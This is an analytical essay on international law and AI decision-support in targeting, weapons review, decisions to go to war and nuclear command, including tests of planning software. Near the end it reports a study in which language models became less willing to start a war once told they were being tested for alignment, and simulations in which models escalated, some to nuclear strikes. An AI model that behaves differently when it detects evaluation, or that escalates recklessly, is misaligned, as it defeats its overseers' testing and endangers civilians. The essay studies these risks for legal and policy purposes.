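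When software only makes recommendations, the practical question is how much the person has to do. In a study included in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, Arthur Holland Michel warns that one complex system can combine several analyses that people used to carry out separately, leaving the user to decide only whether to trust the result. The ICRC proposes much the same remedies as Davison and adds that users must remain free to disregard the output. The treaty itself does not list these remedies, which are proposals for meeting the legal duty.

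Zhou and Greipl write that AI outputs "can inform but must not replace human judgement". They advise particular caution about systems that recommend courses of action or predict how dangerous someone is, and would rule out some uses entirely, including in nuclear command and control. They also warn that AI cannot fix an unlawful targeting policy and may only help an armed force apply it faster and more widely.

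The line between informing human judgment and replacing it is hard to find, because a recommendation also affects how people see the facts. Greipl gives the example of a system that looks for threats by analysing how people walk. The system may flag a civilian as a threat because a disability makes them move in a way the training data did not include. An officer who already expected a threat probably won't notice the mistake. Greipl thinks extra time and similar safeguards may help but are unlikely to be enough.

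Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, apply this concern to how armed forces find, approve and strike targets. Using reports about Israeli operations since October 2023, they argue that AI has entered the steps in which staff identify, select and nominate targets, and that it can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Much of the verification required by Article 57 should happen in those steps. If each officer assumes that an earlier one checked the machine's output, the commander may approve a target that nobody has verified.

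West is more confident, arguing that nothing about AI makes it incompatible with the rules on targeting and that states should concentrate on predictable systems, training and discipline. A commander who lacks confidence that a system will allow compliance is not permitted to use it. West and the ICRC are close on the law itself, since both expect commanders to know a system's limits and to remain responsible. They differ mainly on whether commanders can do this with complex machine learning. West thinks good training and testing can make it possible, while Holland Michel suspects that users may be willing to engage with the output but unable to. Experiments on human reviewers can provide better evidence on this question than the treaty can.

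### Does planning software need a weapons review?

Article 36 of the protocol requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when the state studies the item and continues through development, purchase and adoption. A buyer can't rely on the manufacturer's assurance that a product is lawful. If the article covers planning software, an armed force would have to do its own review of any system it buys from a company such as Palantir or Scale AI.

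The protocol does not define "means of warfare". Buchan uses a common definition that includes non-weapon equipment with a "direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. This definition means that Lavender, Where's Daddy? and the Gospel all need review, because they help people identify targets, even though humans make the final decisions. Software that maps terrain or helps aircraft navigate does not need review.

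Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, derives four criteria from the way states interpret the treaty's terms. An item needs review if it meets all four: it poses a challenge to applying the law of armed conflict, is integral to military decision-making, has a significant impact on operations and contributes to critical offensive capabilities. A program that recommends which launchers to hit probably meets them all. One that drafts several campaign plans would be integral to decision-making and have a significant impact on operations if the staff rely on it. Whether it meets the other two criteria depends on whether its plans affect whom the force attacks and how.

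Supporters of review can also base their argument on the word "method". An ICRC fact sheet says that reviewers must examine both a weapon's design and how the force expects to use it. Even if software is not a means of warfare, using it to select hundreds of targets might be a method. There is also precedent for reviewing more than physical weapons, since many states were reviewing cyber capabilities by 2022, according to an article on the ICRC's blog.

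One argument against reviewing a planning program under Article 36 is that the article is headed "New weapons", and lawyers long treated "means" as another word for weapons. Another is that the reviewers' test, such as whether a new bullet causes unnecessary suffering, is hard to apply to a program that produces a list of options. The list itself causes no injury, and its effect on civilians depends on the attack that someone later orders. A broad reading of the article might also require lawyers to review every map, database and spreadsheet in a headquarters.

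That last objection is weak, because Klonowska's criteria would exclude most spreadsheets. The poor fit of the legal question is a difficulty, but reviewers can do more than approve or prohibit a system. Buchan says they should attach conditions when a system makes compliance harder. For instance, they might approve a vehicle-finding program for use in open desert but not in a town. The argument for review seems clearly stronger than the argument against it when software identifies or ranks targets. Whether software for general campaign planning should be reviewed remains an open question.

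Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries were known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons. The United States conducts them as a matter of policy, says that Article 36 does not reflect customary law, and reviews only weapons and weapon systems. A 1979 US Army regulation limits the components of a weapon system to those with "a direct injuring or damaging effect", which would exclude software that makes recommendations. Israel also reviews weapons but does not call this a customary duty.

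The ICRC also argues that the duty of all states to respect the Geneva Conventions and ensure respect for them requires legal reviews, even by states that are not party to Additional Protocol I. Buchan agrees in part, but considers this duty narrower than the one in Article 36. It would require a review before armed forces field a new system, while Article 36 applies from the study stage and covers all international law that binds the state. Zhou and Greipl say states should consider reviewing all AI decision-support systems that contribute to decisions to use force, at least as a matter of policy.

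A state that reviews its planning software has to decide when an update makes it "new" enough to need another review. Buchan would require one only after a material change, and rejects continuous review. This works for a drone that becomes lighter, but less well for models that engineers keep adjusting. Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-legal tinkering in war* (2026), describes this constant modification and retraining. Klonowska told the University of Amsterdam that small changes to code can have big consequences, and that armed forces usually cannot test updated systems adequately. Without adequate testing, reviewers may not know whether a change is material until after the force has started using the updated system.

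Good test results may also make reviewers too confident. Buchan notes that if nobody can explain why a neural network succeeds in distinguishing soldiers from civilians, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement".

### Who answers for a bad recommendation

Courts and investigators judge a commander by what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. An officer who checked a recommendation properly and attacked a target that later turned out to be civilian has not necessarily broken the law.

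Reliance on software is no defence in itself, but it can be part of one if the commander had good reason to trust the system for that task, knew its limits and looked at other available information. It doesn't help a commander who had seen the system confuse buses with launchers and approved its list anyway. The case is harder when a warning was in the database but not on the screen. A reasonable commander might have been expected to look if a search would have found the warning in seconds, but the answer is less clear if it was one line among millions.

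Not every breach of the targeting rules is a crime. Under the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, a disproportionate attack is a war crime only if the attacker launched it intentionally, knowing that civilian harm would be "clearly excessive". A mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it means the person lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. An officer who sincerely believed a false recommendation might therefore escape conviction, even after checking it carelessly.

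West sets out the customary rule that commanders are also criminally responsible if they knew or had reason to know that subordinates were committing or about to commit war crimes, but failed to take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. West asks whether the commander reasonably understood the system, authorised a lawful and intended use of it, and met a commander's duties if something went wrong.

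This form of responsibility depends on a crime by a subordinate, and a computer program cannot commit one. If an analyst honestly believed the program and committed no crime, the commander is not liable under this rule. West accepts that sometimes nobody will be criminally liable, and distinguishes two such cases. A malfunction is an unforeseeable hardware failure, while an error is an unforeseeable software failure, which is more likely with AI. West adds that wars have always involved civilian deaths for which no individual was criminally responsible.

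The state may still be responsible, because international law treats the acts of armed forces as acts of their state, even if soldiers exceed their orders. A state that breaks the law must stop, offer appropriate guarantees that it won't do so again and make full reparation. West argues that states that want the benefits of autonomous weapons must accept responsibility for indiscriminate or disproportionate attacks that result, because the risk of error is inherent in the technology.

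Extending this to recommendations is reasonable, but it doesn't make the state liable for every wrong target. Article 57 requires "everything feasible", so a state that took every feasible precaution might not have breached it, even if the software was wrong and people died. The law is less settled on whether a state's honest and reasonable mistake can still breach the separate ban on attacking civilians. This question will matter more as armed forces rely on systems they know will sometimes be wrong.

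### Missing, unclear and unenforced rules

West writes that there is no gap in the law on autonomous weapons. Whether there is one for planning software depends on what "gap" means. On some points there is no rule. The protocol sets no minimum time for reviewing a recommendation, and it does not require staff to tell the commander that software produced an option or to keep a record of the options it rejected. A force could skip all of these steps and still comply with Article 57 if its officers took every feasible precaution in other ways.

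More often a rule exists, but lawyers disagree about how it applies. For example, it is unclear whether Article 36 covers a program that drafts campaign plans, or whether an engineer who adjusts a model is planning an attack. States could settle these questions by agreeing on an interpretation or changing their military manuals, without writing a new treaty.

Some rules are clear but hard to enforce. On 28 February 2026, American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran. The duty to verify the target applied whether or not AI was involved. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the attack killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, and that the Defense Department had issued no official statement four and a half months later. To judge whether officers met their duties, outsiders would need to know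 what the system displayed, what other information the officers had and how long they spent on it. Normally only the attacking force holds those records, if it kept them.

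## AI advice on going to war and on nuclear use

Article 57 governs how armed forces attack, whichever side started the war. The United Nations Charter governs resort to force, which is a state's decision to begin using military force. A leader making that decision has to estimate what a rival will do next, and intelligence agencies already use machine learning to help make these estimates.

### When a state may use force

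Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force between states. The Security Council can authorise exceptions, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". A state that uses this right must report to the Council immediately. Customary law also requires the state's use of force to be necessary, meaning that peaceful options would not work, and proportionate, meaning no greater than needed to defeat the attack or threat.

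Lawyers disagree about when a state may use force against an attack it expects. *Machine Learning, Artificial Intelligence, and the Use of Force by States* (Deeks, Lubell and Murray, 2018) sets out the main positions. On a strict reading of Article 51, the state must wait until it is attacked. Some governments and scholars would let it act against an imminent attack if the need to respond is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves neither a choice of means nor time to deliberate, a test that the American secretary of state Daniel Webster wrote in 1842. Others would allow force earlier, against a specific and serious threat, if the state has reached its "last feasible window of opportunity" to stop the attack.

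### A 70 per cent chance of attack

A prime minister might learn that a forecasting model estimates a 70 per cent chance that a neighbouring state will attack within 48 hours. The model recommends striking the neighbour's missile bases first.

A prime minister who receives a model's forecast of an attack needs to know what "attack" covers, because the training data might put border shelling, computer break-ins and invasions under one label. The right of self-defence depends on an armed attack, a term that the International Court of Justice reserves for the gravest uses of force, so a 70 per cent chance of a skirmish at a border post would not justify a strike on missile bases.

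The number itself is hard to check because, as Deeks and colleagues point out, states have carried out relatively few recognised armed attacks since 1945. The circumstances also vary so much that one case may reveal little about another. Weather services, by contrast, can constantly compare their percentages with what happened.

In a hypothetical case, certain troop movements come before 90 per cent of attacks and also occur in 5 per cent of the crises that end peacefully. If one crisis in five leads to an attack, 1,000 crises would produce 180 correct warnings and 40 false alarms, so a warning would mean an 82 per cent chance of attack. If only one crisis in a hundred leads to an attack, there would be 9 correct warnings and about 50 false alarms, and the chance would be about 15 per cent. The same troop movements can therefore lead to very different estimates, depending on how often crises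 are assumed to turn into attacks, and the historical record has too few cases to settle that rate.

The neighbour may also be bluffing. Machine learning finds correlations, and an army that mobilises to frighten a rival can look the same from a satellite as one that mobilises to invade. Deeks and colleagues cite Iraq's movements towards the Kuwaiti border in the 1990s as an example of such posturing. They also describe how an aggressor could use forged videos, fake chatter and attacks routed through a third country's computers so that the victim's software identifies the wrong state as the attacker. The prime minister has two days, but when a South Korean warship sank, the government in Seoul needed weeks to conclude that North Korea was responsible.

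Even if the 70 per cent estimate were perfectly reliable, it would answer only part of the legal question. No treaty sets a percentage at which an attack becomes imminent. On the strict reading, no forecast is enough, because the attack has not begun. Two days probably leave some time for deliberation and some choice of means, which Webster's test does not allow. The "last feasible window" argument depends on whether the country could still defend itself if it waited, which the model has not estimated. If its air defences could stop most of the missiles, or its aircraft could destroy the bases on Tuesday as easily as on Monday, then Monday is not its last feasible window.

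Necessity requires the prime minister to consider other ways of preventing the attack, such as telephoning the neighbour, publishing the intelligence or going to the Security Council. Each could change the likelihood of an attack. So could putting air defences on alert, which might deter the neighbour or convince it that it is about to be attacked. Separate estimates of the likelihood of attack under each response are therefore more useful than a single figure of 70 per cent. Software could help with this. Deeks and colleagues see its ability to work through many options, including peaceful ones, as one of its main attractions.

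The recommendation to strike also depends on how someone has weighed the possible losses. Let p be the probability of attack, L the losses that striking first would avoid if the attack is real, and W the losses that striking would cause if it is not. A program that minimises expected losses will recommend a strike when p × L > (1 − p) × W, or equivalently when p > W ÷ (W + L). If L is 90,000 lives and W is 10,000, it will recommend a strike whenever the probability of attack exceeds 10 per cent. If L and W are equal, the threshold is 50 per cent. The prime minister would need to see these figures and know whether W includes the neighbour's dead. Lower expected losses do not make a strike legally necessary.

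Proportionality here is a wider test than the one in Article 57. It compares the overall harm to the other state with what self-defence requires, so a program that estimates the damage from one bomb covers only a small part of the test. Hitting one command centre might stop the other state's attack with much less force than destroying every base. Deeks and colleagues think algorithms could find such less forceful options, and that software able to assess proportionality as a whole may only be a matter of time.

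On these facts the prime minister has good reason to raise the alert and contact the neighbour, but the forecast alone does not justify a strike. If the prime minister strikes anyway, other governments will want reasons, and Deeks and colleagues doubt that anyone will accept "We went to war because the computer told us to". They object to software that reports only a percentage, and suggest that it also list the evidence behind its forecast, such as satellite images of troop movements, stockpiles and the rival's past behaviour. Leaders could then notice what the list leaves out. Such a list is harder to produce when the software uses a neural network.

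### Does any rule require a human decision?

The Charter places its duties on states and does not specify who within a state must decide. It has no phrase like "those who plan or decide", which the ICRC relies on to argue that the law of armed conflict requires human judgment. The Rome Statute comes closer to implying a human decision-maker, because its crime of aggression applies only to people who can control or direct a state's political or military action. It does not require those people to examine the intelligence themselves.

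Deeks and colleagues treat who has the final say as a question of policy and ethics, and find it hard to imagine a state letting a computer decide to go to war. They worry more about leaders who make the final decision but rely on algorithms for nearly everything that informs it. A small bias in one program's output can grow as it passes through a second program and then a third. Leaders may also defer to a warning of attack because of the consequences if they overruled it and the attack came. Deeks and colleagues call "meaningful human control" a vague and unhelpful standard, and Klonowska later made a similar criticism.

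Cyber defence is the exception, because an attack on a network can be over before a minister can respond. If two states automate their counter-attacks, their systems could start an armed conflict between them before either government knows. Deeks and colleagues would limit the automatic response to the minimum needed to stop the attack, have the system alert a human, and leave any further action to political and military leaders. The proposal is sensible, but no treaty includes it.

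### How AI could change decisions about war

Toni Erskine, of the Australian National University, and Steven Miller, of Harvard, lead a research project on AI and the decision to go to war, funded by Australia's defence department. In *Computer says, “war”* (2026), they introduce thirteen articles from the project and argue that direct use of AI in these decisions is "imminent and inevitable". They point to AI's spread in medicine and criminal justice, rivalry between states, and companies that now market language models to military planners. They also concede that the proposal "remains speculative". The evidence for indirect use is better, since AI already contributes to intelligence analysis, and a cabinet may rely on a briefing that software helped to write even if it has never consulted a chatbot.

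One of the four "complications" the project identifies is that AI displaces the human judgment on which deterrence depends. Governments expect the people on the other side to fear war, hesitate and understand signals. In one scenario Deeks wrote for the project, an autonomous underwater vehicle cannot interpret a warning shot, and the encounter escalates. A forecasting model could make a similar mistake by scoring a gesture of restraint as preparation for an attack. Researchers have explored this danger by putting language models through simulated crises. Deeks also asks how much care a state must have taken to avoid legal responsibility if its system starts a war by mistake. The same question would arise for a leader who acted on a false forecast.

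Besides automation bias, contributors worry that officials who rely on such systems will lose skills they no longer practise. Renic argues that decision-support systems erode a "tragic sensibility", roughly an awareness of how little anyone can foresee in war. Vold is more hopeful and thinks the systems could help tired and frightened people by visualising a situation and reducing the number of options. But a staff may then never discuss an option the software removed, so this benefit depends on leaders being able to see what it removed. Most of this work is conceptual, with the exception of Lushenko's experiments on what makes American officers trust AI in strategic decisions.

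The project also examines opacity. A state that goes to war must justify the decision to its citizens and other governments, which it may be unable to do if nobody understands the analysis behind it. The remaining complication is AI's effect on whole organisations. Erskine and Davis argue that a government with AI embedded throughout its departments may become worse at learning from criticism, and so less responsive to the international rules that restrain it. Sienknecht proposes an advisory AI oversight body, so that designated people take responsibility for decisions that could not otherwise be attributed to anyone. Heng proposes training decision-makers and restructuring their institutions to counter groupthink. Australian National University's *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making* (2025) presented the project's recommendations to the defence department, and a shorter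 version went to the United Nations.

Erskine and Miller call international regulation a "blind spot" because negotiators have rarely discussed limits on AI that advises leaders about war. Such software looks harmless compared with a weapon, much of it also has civilian uses, and governments dislike outside rules on how they deliberate.

### Parliaments, cabinets and secrecy

Many countries require or expect a leader to consult others before going to war, but they make exceptions for emergencies such as a 48-hour warning. Germany's parliament must normally approve armed deployments abroad in advance, but the government may act first when danger is imminent and seek approval afterwards. British governments have accepted a convention, not a law, that the House of Commons should debate military action beforehand except in an emergency.

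The US Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, though presidents have often used force without a declaration. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, and generally to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress authorises the operation. In the report, the president must explain the circumstances and the legal authority for acting, but does not have to disclose that a warning that prompted the action came from a computer model.

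Even a parliament that votes before a war depends on the government's account of the intelligence. The British inquiry into the Iraq war, which reported in 2016, found that the government had presented its judgments about Iraq's weapons with unjustified certainty. A model's estimate of 70 per cent could likewise lose its caveats as it passes from analysts to ministers and then into a speech in parliament.

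Ministers have a better chance of questioning the figure, provided they know where it came from. If the defence ministry, the foreign ministry and the intelligence service all cite the same model, a cabinet may think it has three sources when it has one. Erskine and Miller expect a different problem in Washington, where 18 intelligence organisations may each use their own systems and produce competing recommendations. They fear this would make the advice even harder to understand. Unlike three copies of one forecast, though, competing recommendations would at least show the president that the answer is uncertain.

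Secrecy makes these systems harder to check from outside. Deeks calls this problem the "double black box", which is also the title of a 2025 book. The software is opaque to the people using it, and the security agencies that use it are opaque to the public. Legislators might learn that a model existed and still be unable to find out why it gave its answer. After past wars, investigators have relied on minutes and memoranda to establish who knew what. Logan, another contributor to the Australian project, expects AI to leave gaps in that record. He proposes borrowing rules of evidence from international criminal law, which make it possible to assign responsibility without complete documents. This could help an inquiry years later, but not a cabinet while it is making the decision.

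### What nuclear-armed states have promised

Nuclear use is the only area where governments have made explicit promises about AI and the resort to force. Erskine and Miller find almost no support for automating the decision to use nuclear weapons, even though automation could in principle strengthen deterrence by making retaliation more certain.

Britain's defence AI strategy of June 2022 promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times. That summer, France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted a joint paper, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It commits them to "human control and involvement" whenever an action is "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This is a political commitment rather than a treaty. The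 American *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 used similar words but promised a human "in the loop". At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 61 states backed a non-binding Blueprint for Action that repeated the phrase about informing and executing decisions.

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. The newspaper Dawn reported that an official Chinese summary echoed the statement. It is not legally binding and has no means of verification.

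Congress put a related principle into law in the defence act for fiscal year 2025. Section 1638, the U.S. Congress' *Sense of Congress with respect to use of artificial intelligence*, states a policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, or compromise the checks that confirm an order is genuine. The section sets no procedure, penalty or reporting duty. Bills before Congress in 2026 also contain nuclear clauses.

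The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (resolution 80/23, 2025) demands that "human control and oversight is maintained over command, control and communications systems" for nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico led the drafting, and the Assembly adopted the text on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions.

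No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report that France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Russia thought nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject among themselves before the General Assembly took it up. Pakistan said the text overlooked differences in how those states manage their systems and what they disclose. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), France, the United Kingdom and the United States objected that the resolution gave too little weight to AI's potential benefits, and in the same paragraph repeated their own 2022 commitment to human control. They therefore declined to endorse the resolution's wording on human control without rejecting the principle.

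### Launch only, or warning and planning too

A leader's decision to use nuclear weapons comes late in a long process. Satellites and radar pick up what may be missiles, and analysts or software judge whether the signal is real. Planners have already matched weapons to targets, often long before any crisis. Advisers reduce these plans to a few options and present them to the leader. After the leader chooses, officers confirm that the order is genuine and carry it out. The commitments cover different parts of this process.

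| Commitment | Warning | Target planning and options | The leader's decision | Carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, British and French statement, 2022 | Yes, where "critical to informing" the decision | Probably for options shown in a crisis; unclear for plans made years earlier | Assumed | Yes |
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Section 1638 | No; Congress welcomes AI here | No; Congress welcomes more efficient planning | Assumed | Yes |
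| Resolution 80/23 | Yes, if the warning system counts as part of command and control | Yes, on the same condition | Yes | Yes |

The word "informing" makes the 2022 statement much broader than the Biden and Xi agreement. If software wrongly identified a satellite launch as an attack, other software recommended retaliation, and a president who trusted both gave the order, the agreement with Xi would be satisfied because a human made the decision. Under the 2022 statement, a human would also have had to control the warning and the recommendation. But nobody has said what "critical" means or how much "involvement" is enough, so even an analyst forwarding the computer's warning could count as involvement.

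Section 1638 is the narrowest on this point because its rule about human action applies only after the president has decided. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the section, interprets it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while leaving the final authorisation to a human. That matches the text, in which Congress describes AI as an opportunity to strengthen early warning networks.

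What resolution 80/23 covers depends on the meaning of "command, control and communications system", a term it does not define. Mennesson and Harjani include situational awareness and planning, so by their definition the resolution covers the whole process. But the text specifically rules out only systems that initiate a decision on their own. Switzerland voted in favour but, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), complained that the resolution ignored what is specific about ensuring human control over nuclear weapons.

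A less noticed part of the 2022 paper may be more useful for AI advice than any of these formulas. The three governments say they maintain procedures that give leaders "sufficient time to gather information and consider courses of action" in a crisis. Although this statement does not mention AI or specify a number of minutes, it commits the governments to giving leaders the time they need to question a recommendation, which a commitment to "human control" does not.

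### The case for and against a wider commitment

A promise that covers only launch rules out something no government seems to want, and does little about a leader who decides in person on the basis of false information. Mennesson and Harjani note that data for training and testing nuclear systems are scarce, so software that performs well in simulations may fail in a real emergency. An adversary could also corrupt the training data so that a system ignores certain threats, and the damage might stay hidden until a crisis. Erskine and Miller warn that leaders could endorse outputs they cannot understand or effectively audit. In the United States, this would apply above all to the president, who has sole authority to order nuclear use.

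Opponents of wider commitments can reply that AI might make warning more accurate and give leaders longer to think. If so, a rule that discouraged its use could increase the risk of a mistake. Several states without nuclear weapons shared some of this concern. Japan abstained on the resolution, citing the need to balance risks and opportunities, and Switzerland thought one passage might overstate the danger by implying that AI errors could directly cause a nuclear incident. Another objection is practical, since warning systems process far more signals than people can examine, and requiring approval at each step would use up the minutes that the leader needs.

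That objection is convincing against requiring people to approve every calculation, but it does not apply to requiring them to check the resulting warning against a separate source or to tell the leader which options software removed. Such checks are also compatible with AI's possible benefits. If a system saves time, people can spend some of that time reviewing its output.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. A state can observe a rival's missile test, but it has no obvious way to confirm that the rival's analysts review computer warnings. Governments are reluctant to disclose anything about these systems, partly because describing the safeguards might help an enemy defeat them. A narrow promise such as Biden's and Xi's is easier for rivals to make because it reveals so little, and American and Chinese leaders discussed human control of AI again in their 2026 talks. But secrecy also prevents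 either side from verifying the narrow promise, so the difficulty of verifying broader promises is a weak reason to cover only the launch decision.

States could start by agreeing on what their existing statements on human control mean. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (last reviewed in July 2026) lists such statements from the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, and from India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea. It found no agreed definitions or guidelines on the use of AI in nuclear operations, and no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states about how to put human control into practice.

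## How planning systems produce recommendations and where they go wrong

People can control a recommendation only if they know how it was produced. Planning software takes in data and intelligence, works towards an objective someone has set, generates options, simulates or scores them, ranks them and shows the result to the staff. People make choices at every step, and each step can introduce its own errors.

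### From data to a ranked list

Before the software can help the staff who must capture a bridge within two days, somebody decides which satellite images, reports and unit records it receives, how old they may be and how to convert them into a usable format. If a report of refugees arriving in the town beside the bridge is in an email account that nobody connected to the system, every later step will treat the town as half empty. Training data can cause less obvious errors. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) warns that after fighters misuse one ambulance, a system might start to classify all ambulances as military objectives.

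An officer then states the objective. "Seize the bridge" rules out a plan to cross elsewhere, while "get the brigade across the river" allows one. A badly worded objective can also produce a plan that meets the objective but defeats its purpose, for example by using so much artillery to capture the bridge that it can no longer carry tanks.

Developers decide which actions an option may contain. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early version of the US Army's planning program whose prompt listed two commands: move to a point and fight whatever the unit meets on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. The program had to give every friendly unit one of these commands, and there was no separate command for holding a unit in reserve.

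Next, the software simulates or scores each option. Someone has already decided how the simulated enemy behaves and what earns points. In the COA-GPT test, a plan gained 10 points for each unit that advanced over a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each retreat back over a bridge and each friendly unit lost, so destroying one enemy unit offset losing one friendly unit. The score had no term for harm to civilians. That matters little in a computer game without civilians, but it would be a serious omission in a real headquarters.

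Finally, the software ranks the options and displays some of them. A designer has chosen how many to show and how to word them. Wood and colleagues warn that framing effects, where people choose differently because the same facts are worded differently, can undermine judgment here. A plan that "preserves 90 per cent of the force" may look better than one that "loses 10 per cent" of it.

### How the weights pick the winner

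Suppose option A is an attack through the town behind artillery fire, and option B is a night crossing upstream. The software scores each option from 0 (worst) to 10 (best) on three criteria, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results.

| Option | Speed | Own-force safety | Civilian safety | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
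| A: through the town | 9 | 7 | 3 | **7.2** | 6.0 |
| B: upstream at night | 5 | 6 | 9 | 6.1 | **6.9** |

The river, the enemy and the town are the same in both totals, so the change in weights alone reverses the recommendation. If the weight on own-force safety stays at 0.3, A wins when the weight on civilian safety is below 0.31, and B wins when it is above. An officer who enters 0.30 rather than 0.35 for civilian safety changes the recommendation from B to A, perhaps without noticing.

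Whoever sets the weights has therefore exercised judgment before the commander sees a recommendation. That person may be the commander, a staff officer or an engineer at the supplier who needed default values. Staffs can do the same calculation on paper, but then the weights are visible.

Adding up weighted scores also lets speed make up for danger to civilians. A commander who doesn't want that trade can instead set a minimum score for civilian safety. A minimum of 5 would rule out option A whatever the weights are. Neither total determines whether an attack would be lawful.

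A language model has no list showing how much weight it gives each factor, so researchers have to infer this from its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Each model rated from 0 to 100 how willing it was to order a full-scale war. The prompt set five forecasts to high or low: the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times. Probability of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models, and civilian victims had the largest effect on the other three.

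Chupilkin then added one sentence to the prompt: "You are tested for alignment with human values." Average willingness to start the war fell from 20.7 to 7.3. Civilian victims became the largest factor for 12 models, mainly because success and domestic support lost influence. There was only weak evidence that civilian victims gained influence. The scenario was very simple, but the result is a warning for anyone who buys such software. If a model can detect that it is in a safety test, the test may measure priorities that the model will not apply in a headquarters.

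### Tests of machine-made options

The 2024 test of COA-GPT used a modified version of the computer game StarCraft II, in which 16 friendly units had to cross a river and destroy 17 enemy units. COA-GPT, which ran on versions of GPT-4, wrote plans in seconds. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the program and simulated each plan ten times. After human corrections, the best version scored 3.4 per cent below a human expert who played the scenario 15 times.

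The program's plans also lost more friendly units than the expert or older AI methods did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this happened because the program gave each unit a single order at the start, while the others could keep adjusting. The enemy was undemanding, since its ground units defended fixed positions. The program's results also depended partly on human corrections, one of which told it to send both aviation units against the enemy's aviation.

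In 2025 the US Air Force compared software with military crews in a series of experiments called DASH. In the second experiment, held that summer, six company teams and one military team had two weeks to build tools that match weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools answered in under ten seconds, offered 30 times as many options as people working alone and were about as accurate as those people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute checking each solution would need five hours for a single problem.

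Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme, was more cautious in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the software's options would have worked. The mistakes were subtle, such as not accounting for the right sensor in certain weather. An officer could easily miss such a mistake because the rest of the plan looks sound.

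The third experiment, that autumn, gave American, Canadian and British personnel broader problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. In the Air Force article *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, explained why this comparison favoured the machines. The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people often forgot or misremembered what was in them. The company behind the best tool had reformatted the spreadsheets and converted the written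 guidance so that its software could use them. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating options was one of 13 steps towards a plan a force could carry out.

The results also call for caution because the 97 per cent figure comes from the best tool, while the 48 per cent figure describes typical human performance. The simulation could not fully include weather, which was involved in the error the general cited from the previous experiment, so the organisers added its effects by hand. Neither article explains whether judges considered danger to civilians when deciding if an option was viable. The experiments are good evidence that software can quickly produce usable options for a well-defined problem with carefully prepared data, but much weaker evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff doing familiar work.

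### Language models in simulated crises

No one can certify a decision about war as "tactically valid", so researchers put language models through simulated crises and record what they choose. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4, its untuned version GPT-4-Base, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. In each run, one model controlled eight imaginary nations for 14 turns. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and some runs included nuclear strikes even though no nation had attacked another at the start. The researchers scored escalation with weights they chose themselves, such as 4 points for posturing and 60 for nuclear action. Different weights would change the scores, but not the finding that some models used nuclear weapons.

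*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with people in a wargame about a fictional crisis near Taiwan. The 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, recommended actions to the American president, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

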